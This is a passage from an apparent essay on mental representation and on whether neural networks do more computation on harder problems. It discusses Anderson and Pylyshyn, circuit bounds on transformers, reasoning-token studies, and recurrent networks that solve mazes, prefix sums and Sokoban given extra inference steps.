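In both theories, the gradual change is an assumption about the process. A defender of pictures might object that a number need not change slowly, but Anderson replies that a picture need not turn slowly either, since a computer can rotate an image by 180 degrees as easily as by 10.

The theorem is limited because its mimic takes one step for each step of the original. The mimic can replace pictures with propositions, but it doesn't replace a long calculation with a lookup, which would generally take a different amount of time.

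### The replies

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies he alleges is the belief that an invertible function $f$ links the corresponding states of rival theories. This objection has some force. The proposition "the cat is next to the dog" doesn't specify which animal is on the left, but an ordinary picture of them has to show one of them on the left. If the mind used the same picture for "the cat is to the left of the dog", two different propositions would correspond to one picture, and $f$ would have no inverse.

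Anderson can repair this case by adding a label to the picture to mark the order as unknown. The picture theory he defends already allows verbal labels. So the theorem still holds, but the repaired theory is less purely pictorial than the one people set out to test.

Hayes-Roth also rejects the idea that propositional theories deserve equal credibility because they can account for data that support image theories. Anderson's paper had discussed a similar complaint, that it matters which theory predicted a result and which had to change afterwards. Anderson credits a successful prediction to the representation and process together, and says that psychologists should normally modify a theory that fails to predict a result and abandon it only when a much simpler one appears. He answered Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn, his other main critic, in *Further arguments concerning representations for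 mental imagery* (1979).

Pylyshyn restates his side in *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), a book chapter about how to identify the mind's basic operations. He argues that psychology is no worse off than physics, where one could also invent laws that fit every observation so far and imply that the earth is flat. Scientists reject such theories because they have to be adjusted whenever new data arrive. This doesn't really answer Anderson, whose mimics also match the original on future observations and so never need a separate adjustment.

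His other, better reply is that response times are a different kind of evidence from responses, because a theory should explain the times by the process it proposes for producing the answer. A program that prints "yes" and "435 milliseconds" for a one-digit series fits Sternberg's average, but it doesn't explain why the answer took that long.

### Counting steps as well as answers

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, recommended comparing representations by asking in which sense they are equivalent, since no neutral language exists for describing them. Pylyshyn proposes a sense that goes beyond giving the same answers, called complexity equivalence. Two procedures must also use resources, such as steps or memory, in the same way as the input changes. Because different machines need different amounts for the same job, he compares resource use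 only up to a linear change of scale. If $r_A(x)$ and $r_B(x)$ are the steps that two procedures take on input $x$, we can write this as

$$r_A(x) = a\,r_B(x) + b \quad \text{for every } x, \text{ with } a > 0.$$

Several fixed steps in a row can count as one larger step. A loop can't, if the number of repetitions depends on the input.

His example is a method of looking up symbols in a table. On a computer that can go directly to a memory location, the number of steps hardly depends on the size of the table. A Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that stores everything along one tape, can imitate the method, but the number of steps then grows as the square of the number of entries. The two procedures therefore aren't complexity-equivalent, even though they give the same answers.

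Requiring response times to match rules out some mimics. An instant lookup isn't equivalent to a search that takes longer for longer lists. Two searches that read the same list from opposite ends aren't equivalent either, because one finds an item near the start quickly and the other finds it slowly.

But many rivals pass. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that might calculate

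$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n$$

or might end with $+(2n - n)$ instead of $+n$. Buller insists that these are different procedures because they go through different intermediate states. If each arithmetic operation takes a fixed time, however, the second only adds a constant number of steps, so the two are complexity-equivalent. The serial and shared-capacity searches also tie, since both do $n$ comparisons' worth of work in the same total time.

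A lookup can also be designed to pass the test. It could find the answer at once and then count to $n$ before reporting it. Its steps would then grow with the length of the list, though the extra ones contribute nothing to the answer. Pylyshyn recognises a similar problem in people, since someone asked to imagine scanning a picture may just wait for as long as they think real scanning would take. He treats complexity equivalence as necessary but not sufficient for two procedures to be the same.

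### Which steps are basic?

The test also needs a list of basic operations. In the tilted-letter task, putting the same letter on a 20-by-20 grid instead of a 10-by-10 grid raises the number of squares from 100 to 400. If moving one square is a basic operation, each small turn then takes four times as much work, whereas changing the axis number still takes one step. If turning the whole grid is a basic operation, each small turn also takes one step, regardless of the grid's size.

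Experiments on complexity don't settle whether the mind handles a whole shape in one operation. Anderson describes a study by Cooper and Podgorny in which people recognised shapes with 24 points as quickly as shapes with 6. He points out that a mind with many parallel processors could do the extra work in the same time until it ran out of spare ones. The incorrect versions of the complex shapes also had more points out of place, so people could have caught them while remembering a smaller fraction of the shape.

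Pylyshyn offers a separate test, which he calls cognitive penetrability. If an operation changes in a sensible way when a person learns something new or adopts a new goal, it depends on what the person believes or wants, and it can't be basic. Passing the test doesn't prove that an operation is basic. He says that there are no necessary and sufficient conditions for being basic and that the notion is relative to a theory. He also allows that long practice can turn a slow sequence of steps into a new basic operation, much as a compiler turns part of a program into an efficient subroutine.

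Buller argues that timings measure a physical process, so we can't infer the number of steps from them unless we know how long each step takes. Suppose people take longer on problem 1 than on problem 2. A theory that assigns 10 steps to problem 1 and 20 to problem 2 can still fit the timings if the steps differ in length. Buller cites neuron firing times between 0.2 and 0.5 milliseconds. If each step is one firing, and problem 1 uses the slowest neurons and problem 2 the fastest, the problems take 5 and 4 milliseconds. He concludes that we can generally use timings to choose between theories only if each theory also specifies which type of brain state carries out each basic step.

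He makes an exception for cases where one task includes every step of another plus some more, and each kind of step always corresponds to the same kind of brain state. The task with more steps must then take more time. Searching five digits plausibly involves the same comparisons as searching four, plus one. Sternberg's inference from times to extra work is therefore safer than a comparison of two unrelated problems, though it still doesn't distinguish serial from shared-capacity search.

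### What Anderson thought could settle it

Anderson thought that directly observing the brain working on pictures or propositions would settle the matter, but that scientists were unlikely to manage it. The evidence he had was much less direct. For example, the right hemisphere might be better at spatial tasks because it stores pictures, because it stores propositions about visual things, or because it has procedures that are good at spatial tasks and use the same propositions as the left.

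He had some hope that parsimony and efficiency could establish how many kinds of representation people have, although not what they are like. The two criteria gave different answers. A single abstract code would be more parsimonious, because one set of laws could then cover both visual and verbal information. His argument from efficiency drew on the programming language INTERLISP, which has separate formats for lists, arrays and strings because forcing everything into lists wastes a lot of computation. By analogy, people should have three codes, for abstract, spatial and verbal information. Buller doubts that we can assume the brain is efficient, citing Sternberg's search that continues after finding a match. But that search may be efficient if Sternberg is right that stopping to check would take longer.

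Anderson preferred to build a theory that predicts human behaviour across many situations and not worry about whether an equivalent one exists. Such a theory can still be refuted, and an experiment that refutes it also refutes all its equivalents.

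## Whether a network computes more on harder problems

If a network works its answers out, its computation should grow as problems get harder. Anyone who runs a network can count its operations, which psychologists cannot do with a person. The main difficulty in testing this prediction, or even in applying Pylyshyn's standard of matching resource use, is therefore deciding what to count, because people often confuse three quantities.

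- Computation available is the most that the network could do before it has to answer.
- Computation performed is what it actually does.
- Computation that affects the answer is the part whose removal would change the answer.

For example, suppose a network may write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it answers. On one question it writes 5,000, and deleting the last 3,000 would leave the answer unchanged. The three quantities are then 64,000 tokens, 5,000 and at most 2,000.

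Only an intervention can measure the third quantity, and even that can miss some of it. If a network computes the same sum in two places, deleting either copy alone doesn't change the answer, even though the answer depends on having one of them.

### One pass through a fixed stack of layers

Most current language networks are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions and then transforms its own list. Each pass through the stack produces one token.

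In a single pass, the network performs the same operations on two questions of the same length, whether they are easy or hard. Adding words to a question increases the number of operations, even if the words are irrelevant, but not the number of layers. We can't infer from a constant count whether the network looks answers up, because the three-step solver that Gregor and LeCun trained also does the same amount of work on every image patch.

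The number of layers needn't grow even when a problem seems to require a long sequence of steps. Suppose a network has to say whether an odd number of $n$ switches are on. One method reads the switches in order and changes its verdict at every switch that is on, which takes $n$ steps. Another uses two layers. In the first, $n$ units work in parallel, and unit $k$ outputs 1 if at least $k$ switches are on. The second layer adds the outputs with alternating signs:

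$$[\text{count} \ge 1] - [\text{count} \ge 2] + [\text{count} \ge 3] - \dots$$

The alternating sum is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$ with three switches on and $1 - 1 = 0$ with two. For 30 switches, the network needs 30 units and a sum, while a table of answers needs about a billion rows. The network is not a table, but its depth is two for any number of switches.

### Circuit bounds

Complexity theory gives limits on what a single pass can compute as inputs get longer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, assume that every number inside a transformer has at most $O(\log n)$ bits when the input has $n$ tokens. Doubling the input's length raises this limit by only a fixed number of bits. They also assume that the layers' calculations need little memory. Real networks use a fixed precision, often 16 or 32 bits, which is stricter than the $O(\log n)$ limit once inputs are long enough.

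They prove that a class of circuits called uniform $\mathsf{TC}^0$ can simulate any such transformer. These circuits consist of threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) $k$ of their inputs are on. The number of layers is fixed, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with $n$. "Uniform" means that a single program using very little memory can write out the circuit for any input length.

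If uniform $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, then a single pass can't solve linear equations exactly at every size or always decide whether a given grammar generates a given string. Under a similar assumption about NP, it also can't always decide whether a list of logical conditions is satisfiable. Both assumptions are widely believed but unproved. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond practical use, so the result doesn't depend on the logarithmic limit.

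At any one input size, however, the bound excludes very little. A two-layer circuit with up to about a billion gates can hold a complete table for 30 yes-or-no inputs, using one gate for each pattern whose answer is "yes" and a final gate that fires if any of them does. Using tables for ever longer inputs would break the polynomial limit, but a circuit family can use tables for up to 30 inputs and another method for longer ones, because a limit on growth allows any finite number of exceptions. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise say that their results don't rule out practical transformers solving hard problems when $n$ is small.

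The bound also can't be used to choose between decompositions of a network, since they all compute the same function. Counting layers is more useful for a particular network. If each step of a method needs at least one layer, an 80-layer network can't carry out 1,000 such steps in sequence in one pass. It could still reach the same answer by a shortcut, as with the switches.

### Do harder problems use deeper layers?

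A single pass can still vary in the third quantity. All the layers run on every question, but an easy question might need only the first few, while a hard one might need many layers, each building on the last.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for such chains, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, a network that Meta released in 2024. Each layer $l$ adds a contribution $c_l$ to a running total that the next layer reads. They ran the network normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured the relative change in every later layer's contribution:

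$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert},$$

where $\bar{c}_l$ is the contribution after the skip. If layer 50 builds on a result from layer 20, skipping layer 20 should change layer 50's contribution a lot.

On school mathematics problems, skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the layers after it and almost none on the processing of later tokens. The second-half layers still mattered for predicting the next token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly refine the next token's probabilities and don't compute intermediate results for later use.

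To compare easy and hard questions, they gave each layer an importance $e_l$, based on its effect on later tokens, and calculated a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. For example, if only layers 10, 20 and 30 matter, with importances 1, 2 and 1, the score is 20. If the importances change to 1, 1 and 2, it rises to 22.5.

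They used 20 random questions for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 20 for each number of linked facts in MQuAKE, where a two-link question might ask where a certain book's author was born. The score did not rise with difficulty in either set. In an arithmetic example on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they erased the information about one token at a time, at different layers. The later steps of the sum did not depend on deeper layers than the earlier steps did.

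Csordás and colleagues take this to mean that the networks don't break a problem into parts, solve the parts and combine the results. That conclusion seems too strong, because the depth score measures where the important layers are, not how much work they do in parallel. The two-layer network for switches does more work as $n$ grows, but still uses the same two layers. MATH's levels are also only a rough proxy for the number of dependent steps, and 20 questions per level could be too few to detect a small effect.

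Their own smaller experiments gave a different result. Networks of 244 million parameters, trained from scratch on a mathematics dataset, all used more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, and stronger still when networks were trained to predict only the answer and not the question. Training on the answer alone also raised MoEUT's accuracy on calculations longer than those in training from 36% to 63%, but raised an ordinary transformer's only from 41% to 48%. An already trained Llama network given further training on mathematics showed no such growth in depth on most examples. Answering in a single pass therefore doesn't by itself produce a flat depth score, which depends at least partly on design and training.

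A flat score is compatible with both descriptions. If the network stores its answers, the score should be flat because a lookup doesn't have to go deeper for a harder question. If the network works its answers out, the score could still be flat because the network may run a solver for a fixed number of steps and return whatever it has by then. In that case, accuracy should fall once problems need more steps than the network allows. But a lookup table that lacks rows for the largest problems would also fail on them.

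### Networks that write out their steps

A network can get around its fixed depth by writing tokens, because each token becomes input to the next pass. An 80-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore chain up to 80,000 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their bound does not cover a transformer that reads its own output. Developers now train "reasoning" networks to write long intermediate steps before they answer, and these networks can vary how much they compute by writing more or less.

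Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks write more on harder problems in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used five networks or settings from early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and high effort, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller network trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The problems were four puzzles that an experimenter can enlarge without changing the rules. The Tower of Hanoi involves moving a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. A puzzle about swapping $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The other two involved ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

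In 25 attempts at each puzzle size, the networks at first wrote more as the puzzles grew. They began to write less near the size at which accuracy fell to zero, although most attempts were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens. This drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, the networks often found a correct solution early and then tried incorrect ones, so part of the computation contributed nothing to the answer.

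The rise is hard to explain if the network does a simple lookup, and the fall is hard to explain if it runs a solver that computes as much as each problem requires. But both accounts remain possible, because a solver can have a rule for giving up, and a network that learned typical lengths from examples may have seen no examples of very large puzzles.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which its human authors credit mostly to the AI system Claude Opus, objects that the experiments confused reasoning with writing out the answer. It also argues that some of the puzzles had no solution and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river puzzles with six or more pairs of people, but they reply that the failures begin well within the token limits.

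A rough calculation supports each side at different sizes. The instructions asked for the full list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer, so if writing one move takes eight tokens, 12 disks would take about 65,500 tokens, which is over the limit. Eight disks would take only about 4,100, yet the networks had already begun to fail at that size.

Accuracy could fall on larger puzzles even if the network used the right procedure throughout. If it made a mistake on 1% of moves, it would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. Its first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average, which is close to where Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake typically came with ten disks. But a constant error rate can't explain why the networks wrote less on the hardest puzzles, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle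 almost every time and failed on a river puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of the larger river puzzles, which would make the network's difficulties depend on what it saw in training.

They also gave the networks an algorithm for the puzzle, and accuracy collapsed at about the same sizes. They consider this surprising, since following instructions should take less computation than finding a solution. This is a fair point for the Tower of Hanoi, but the algorithm they supplied for the checkers puzzle is itself a trial-and-error search, so the network still has to do most of the work of finding a solution.

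The problem sizes at which these networks failed don't indicate what systems can do in late 2026. But the study is still evidence that a network can write less as a problem gets larger.

### Reasoning length and human response times

Experimenters can measure a puzzle's difficulty by its size, but human response times provide a measure that doesn't depend on counting moves. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compares the number of tokens a reasoning network writes with the time people take on the same problems. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the 2025 study used DeepSeek-R1 and seven kinds of task, then repeated the comparison with five other networks. Token counts predicted differences in response time between items within a task and between tasks. MIT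 News reports that arithmetic took the least effort for both people and networks, and that ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, took the most.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* finds the same match between human and network effort when the task is to choose the best explanation for some facts. It describes the match as a regularity that needs explaining and doesn't claim that the brain and the network use the same mechanism. This limit is sensible because other results make a shared mechanism doubtful.

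Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested gpt-oss-120b, an open network from OpenAI, on six of the same tasks. Changing how much it wrote barely affected its accuracy on five of them, so on those tasks much of the writing apparently didn't affect the answer. The network also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding one-digit numbers, while people took longer on the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the original correlation arises because harder problems come with longer worked solutions in the training data, and the network may reproduce those lengths even when the answer doesn't depend on the extra writing. De Varda and colleagues dispute this in a reply, *Reasoning traces are linked to accuracy and capture key dimensions of problem complexity*.

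Two other preprints separate writing more on hard problems from using the extra writing well. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that a higher effort setting on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b did not change the match with human times, and interprets this as a sign that training fixed the pattern in advance and the network doesn't work it out for each problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) finds that token counts rise with item difficulty, but that networks write more on the items they get wrong, while people spend less time on the items they get wrong.

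In a study by Zhang and colleagues, reported in The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result. The second task contains the first, and Buller accepted timings as evidence of extra steps only in such cases. Even here, the task with more steps used fewer tokens, so token counts can't reliably measure the number of steps in a calculation.

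A network can show a correlation with human response times without varying its computation. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which compares people with reasoning networks on dilemmas about moderating online content, cites earlier research in which networks were more confident on the logic problems that people answered faster. That research measured confidence as the gap in log-probability between the best answer and the next best. A network that answers in a single pass can show this pattern while doing the same amount of computation on every item of the same length. If training then taught it to write more when it was less confident, its token counts would correlate with human response times even if the extra tokens contributed nothing to its answers.

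### Does the rate of growth tell us more?

An increase in computation on harder problems is weak evidence by itself, since a network can always do unnecessary work. How fast the computation grows with problem size looks more promising, because different procedures need different numbers of steps.

Suppose a network is asked which disk moves on move $k$ of the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi, where disk 1 is the smallest. The answer is a single number, so its length is not a confounder. One method is to play out the solution up to move $k$. A shortcut is to count how many times 2 divides $k$ and add 1. For instance, 2 divides 512 nine times, so disk 10 moves on move 512. A third method is to look up row $k$ in a table.

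| Disks | Most moves to play out | Most halvings with the shortcut | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 4 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 19 | 1,048,575 |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | 49 | about $10^{15}$ |

If a network's step count doubles with each added disk, the network could be playing out the moves or slowly reading a table, much like the lookup that counts to $n$ before it reports. A reader that goes down the table one row at a time reaches row $k$ after $k$ steps, exactly as the simulation does, so the step count fits both equally well.

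The rate is also hard to establish in practice. A quadratic curve that exactly fits the Hanoi move counts for three, four and five disks predicts 55 moves for six, where the true number is 63. With noisy token counts, an experimenter could easily miss the difference. The gap is clear by eight disks, where the curve predicts 127 moves and the true number is 255, but the 2025 networks stopped solving the puzzle at about that size.

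A low count is much more informative than a matching one because it can rule out a long calculation, as it did for the board-game search. It can't rule out a table, but a large enough puzzle can. With 50 disks, the table would need about $7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, over 400 times what a trillion 16-bit weights can hold. If the network correctly answered randomly chosen questions about 50 disks in a few hundred steps, it would have to be using the shortcut or some other compact method.

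This would rule out both the full table and the long simulation without requiring a choice of description language or a penalty for computation. But it wouldn't locate a boundary between a model and an inference procedure, because one could still treat the halving rule as either.

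## Giving the same network more or fewer steps

In those experiments, the network's own output determined how much it computed. An experimenter can instead change the number of inference steps and keep the weights fixed, so any change in the answers must come from the added or removed steps.

Recurrent networks are the easiest to test this way because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly. An encoder turns the input into a grid of numbers, the block updates the grid a chosen number of times, and a final part computes the answer from it. A network trained with 10 repetitions can run 200 after training without any new weights.

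If such a network uses a general procedure, more steps should improve its answers and let it solve larger problems than those it was trained on. Once it has settled on an answer, further steps should not change that answer. A network that looks up stored answers should stop improving once the lookup is finished, and should fail on larger problems however many steps it runs.

Changing the budget also makes the condition for a decomposition stricter. The network computes a different function $f_k$ for each number of steps $k$, so a model $m$ and a procedure $i$ must now satisfy

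$$i(m, x, k) = f_k(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every budget } k.$$

The extreme pairs still pass, although a table now needs a row for every combination of input and budget.

### Prefix sums and mazes

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on 32-bit strings. At each position, the network had to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd, so the correct output for 1, 0, 0, 1 is 1, 1, 1, 0. The trained networks solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings when they ran for 9 to 11 steps, and over 90% when they ran for longer. Ordinary networks, in which each layer has its own weights, solved at most 53%, even with 132 to 528 layers.

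The results for mazes were similar. The networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes and then had to mark every square of the shortest path correctly in 13-by-13 mazes. They solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 steps, the number used in training, and over 70% with 25. Extra steps helped only a little on chess puzzles harder than those in training. On strings and mazes of the same size as in training, extra steps lowered accuracy by tenths of a percent.

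Part of such a gain can come simply from letting information travel farther. In the string networks, each layer passes information only one position along, so in a shallow network, information from the beginning of a long string can't reach the end. But 10 steps make 44 layers, enough to cross a 40-bit string, so the extra steps must have done more than carry information across.

The results fit the third prediction, that answers should settle, less well. In one maze, the output was correct for two steps and then a few squares flipped. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the answer from the step with the highest confidence.

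### Too many steps

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) named this decline "overthinking" and found that it could destroy accuracy completely. The earlier networks received the problem only once, at the start, so errors that built up over many steps could erase their record of the problem.

Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, called recall, gives the block a fresh copy of the problem at every step. For the second, they run the network for a random number of steps, treat the result as a new starting point, and train the network to reach the solution from there after another random number of steps. This discourages behavior tied to a particular step, such as an operation that happens only on step five.

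| Network | 512-bit strings solved | 59-by-59 mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Without recall or the new training | 0% | None |
| With recall only | About 97%, but in twice as many steps | 83% |
| With recall and the new training | 97%, in about 200 steps | 97% |

These networks were trained only on 32-bit strings and 9-by-9 mazes, and ran for at most 30 steps during training. They also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 by 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. Solving one 801-by-801 maze took 20,000 steps.

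A full table for 512-bit strings would need about $10^{154}$ rows, so these networks can't contain one. But they could contain a four-row table that gives the new running answer for each combination of the old running answer and the next bit. Applying this table 512 times solves the longest strings. As with the halving rule for the Tower of Hanoi, one can count the four rows as part of either the model or the procedure.

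Bansal and colleagues also interfered with the networks partway through. When they erased the grid of numbers after 50 steps, the networks with recall solved the maze again. When they replaced the grid for maze A with one from maze B, those networks went back to solving A. This is good evidence that the steps keep using the problem and don't just preserve an early answer.

Success on somewhat larger problems doesn't guarantee success on much larger ones. In a side experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalised networks for slow answers during training. These networks exceeded 99% accuracy in training and solved 93.8% of 33-by-33 mazes, but none of the 59-by-59 mazes.

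A scalable procedure may still not be the right one. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, changed properties of the test mazes other than size and found that networks from the earlier work failed in several ways. More varied training fixed some of the failures but did not improve performance on harder mazes.

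A network that solved mazes by repeatedly filling in dead ends would pass all three parts of the budget test without having a general model of mazes. The standard method of generating the training mazes gives them no loops, so filling in the dead ends leaves only the path. This procedure improves with more steps, stops changing once it has found the path, and works on mazes of any size. But in a maze with a loop, it may leave both sides of the loop open and never narrow them to a single path.

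### Starting from a different place

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed a way to predict which networks will benefit from extra steps. A network is path independent if, for a given input, it ends up in the same state wherever it starts. They illustrate the idea with two rules:

$$x \leftarrow x + 1, \qquad x \leftarrow \frac{x + 1}{2}.$$

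Under the first rule, the result depends on the starting number and the number of steps, and extra steps don't correct a bad start. Under the second rule they do, because the sequence approaches 1 from either starting number we tried. Starting from 0 gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and starting from 9 gives 5, 3 and 2.

Anil and colleagues measure this by running a network on two inputs and recording the final states. They then run the network on each input again, starting from the other input's final state, and score how closely each input's new final state points in the same direction as its old one. The highest possible score is 1.

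They also searched for starting states that would make a network fail. On 13-by-13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze from its usual starting state and from the states found by the search. A network with a score of 0.32 had 87% accuracy from its usual starting state and 0% from the states found by the search.

Across networks with different depths, learning rates and training methods, those with higher scores were more accurate when given many steps. Some other difference between the networks could explain this, so Anil and colleagues changed the property directly. They retrained 12 prefix-sum networks with random starting states on half the examples, or with random numbers of steps, and both scores and accuracy rose. When they penalised the networks for reaching the same state from different starts, both fell. Some five-layer networks did badly with the number of steps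 used in training but answered perfectly when given many more.

A path-independent network's internal state doesn't have to stop changing. One maze network ended in a repeating cycle of states and was still 99.98% accurate. So we should count a procedure as settled when its answers stop changing, even if its internal state keeps changing.

Path independence explains why extra steps help, but a path-independent network can still store its answers. The rule $x \leftarrow (x+1)/2$ approaches 1 because the 1 is written into the rule. If we replace that 1 with an entry $a$ from a table, chosen according to the input, the rule becomes $x \leftarrow (x+a)/2$. The new rule gets closer to the correct answer with every step and settles on it from any starting point, but it is just slowly retrieving a stored number. It fails only when an input has no entry in the table. Success on larger problems is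 therefore much better evidence that a network works out its answers than improvement with more steps or a stable result.

### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game by reward alone, without giving it the rules or a search program.

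Most later work uses a version that has three layers with memory, arranged as a grid that matches the puzzle. The network runs through these layers three times before each move, then carries its memory over to the next move. After training on up to 900,000 levels with four boxes each, it solved 99% of new levels of the same kind.

Guez and colleagues gave the network more computation by forcing it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Its input stayed the same during these steps, so it gained no information. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler network whose memory was a flat list did not improve, which suggests that memory alone isn't enough to benefit from extra steps.

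When the number of boxes in a level increased to seven, the network's success rate fell by only 3.5%. The rate fell by 18.5% for a smaller version and by 34% for an earlier agent that simulated future moves.

Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach, which counts an agent as planning if it generalises to new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra thinking time. They didn't claim to know what happened inside the network. Their results support the claim that it plans in this behavioural sense, but don't establish that it contains a model of Sokoban that a planning procedure uses.

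*Thinker* (2023) describes a Sokoban agent that plans with an explicit learned world model, so it certainly has both a model and a separate inference procedure. The agent was trained with a planning length of 20 steps and tested with other lengths, and more planning improved its results significantly. The extra-step test therefore gives the expected result for an agent designed with this split, but it gives a similar result for Guez and colleagues' network, which was not designed that way.

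### What the extra steps do

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained the network and found that six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but that the rate dropped slightly beyond 16. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed the improvement with up to five extra steps on both medium and hard levels.

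Extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. The network solved some levels only with extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early. Waiting gave it time to avoid a push that would block the rest of the solution.

The trained network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Most of these circles start in the first five steps of a level. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with standing still for the same time, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. So the circles mostly seem to be a way of getting more computation.

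These results are hard to reconcile with a lookup, but two kinds of procedure could still explain them, since both need time and do better with more of it. A search generates several possible plans, evaluates them and picks the best. Gradual refinement starts with a rough plan and repeatedly corrects it using learned rules of thumb, such as "don't push a box into a corner".

Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively favour refinement. They found a plan inside the network that improves from step to step, but no values that the network could use to compare rival plans. The extra time a level needed also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They acknowledge that the network could be searching in a different order from A*, so this second result is weak evidence.

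Very large budgets would distinguish the two better. An exhaustive search with enough memory eventually solves every solvable level, whereas refinement can get stuck on a bad plan. The slight drop beyond 16 steps looks more like refinement. So do the results on long zigzag levels, which are easy to understand but take many moves. The network solved these levels up to a size of 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many steps it had.

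Neither result is decisive. A search with limited memory would also stop improving. Taufeeque and colleagues also had to replace the network's final part with a simpler one to run it on larger grids. The replacement was only 78% accurate on medium levels, so it may have caused some of the failures.

The refinement reading weakens the case that the network has a compact model of the rules. It doesn't really support the idea that the network stores answers either, because refinement does substantial work for each input. "Don't push a box into a corner" is partly a fact about Sokoban and partly advice about how to search, and the budget test gives us no reason to put it in $m$ rather than in $i$.

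### Recurrent language networks

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a language network of 3.5 billion parameters that can take extra steps before producing each token. It has two layers to read the input, a block of four layers that repeats, and two layers to produce the output. With 32 repetitions, these eight layers act like a network of $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

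The design borrows from the maze networks. The block receives the input again at every step and starts from a random state. The number of steps in training varies randomly around an average of about 32. Geiping and colleagues hoped that a network with few weights and a lot of computation would tend to learn strategies instead of memorising.

They report that more repetitions improve results on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically, up to a computing load equivalent to that of a network with 50 billion parameters. Accuracy levels off after fewer repetitions on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, than on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as we would expect if the mathematics takes more work.

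The figure of 50 billion corresponds to roughly the average number of steps used in training. The repeating block has about 1.5 billion parameters, so 32 repetitions plus the other layers come to about 50 billion. The improvement up to that point shows that the network uses its steps, but an ordinary network would also get worse if someone removed most of its layers. The maze networks provide much stronger evidence of a general procedure because they ran for hundreds of times as many steps as in training and solved problems far beyond the training range.

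Later work suggests that this kind of extrapolation is difficult for language networks. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) discusses Geiping and colleagues' network and a more capable successor, Ouro, and describes such networks as responding unreliably to extra steps.

### Small recursive reasoners

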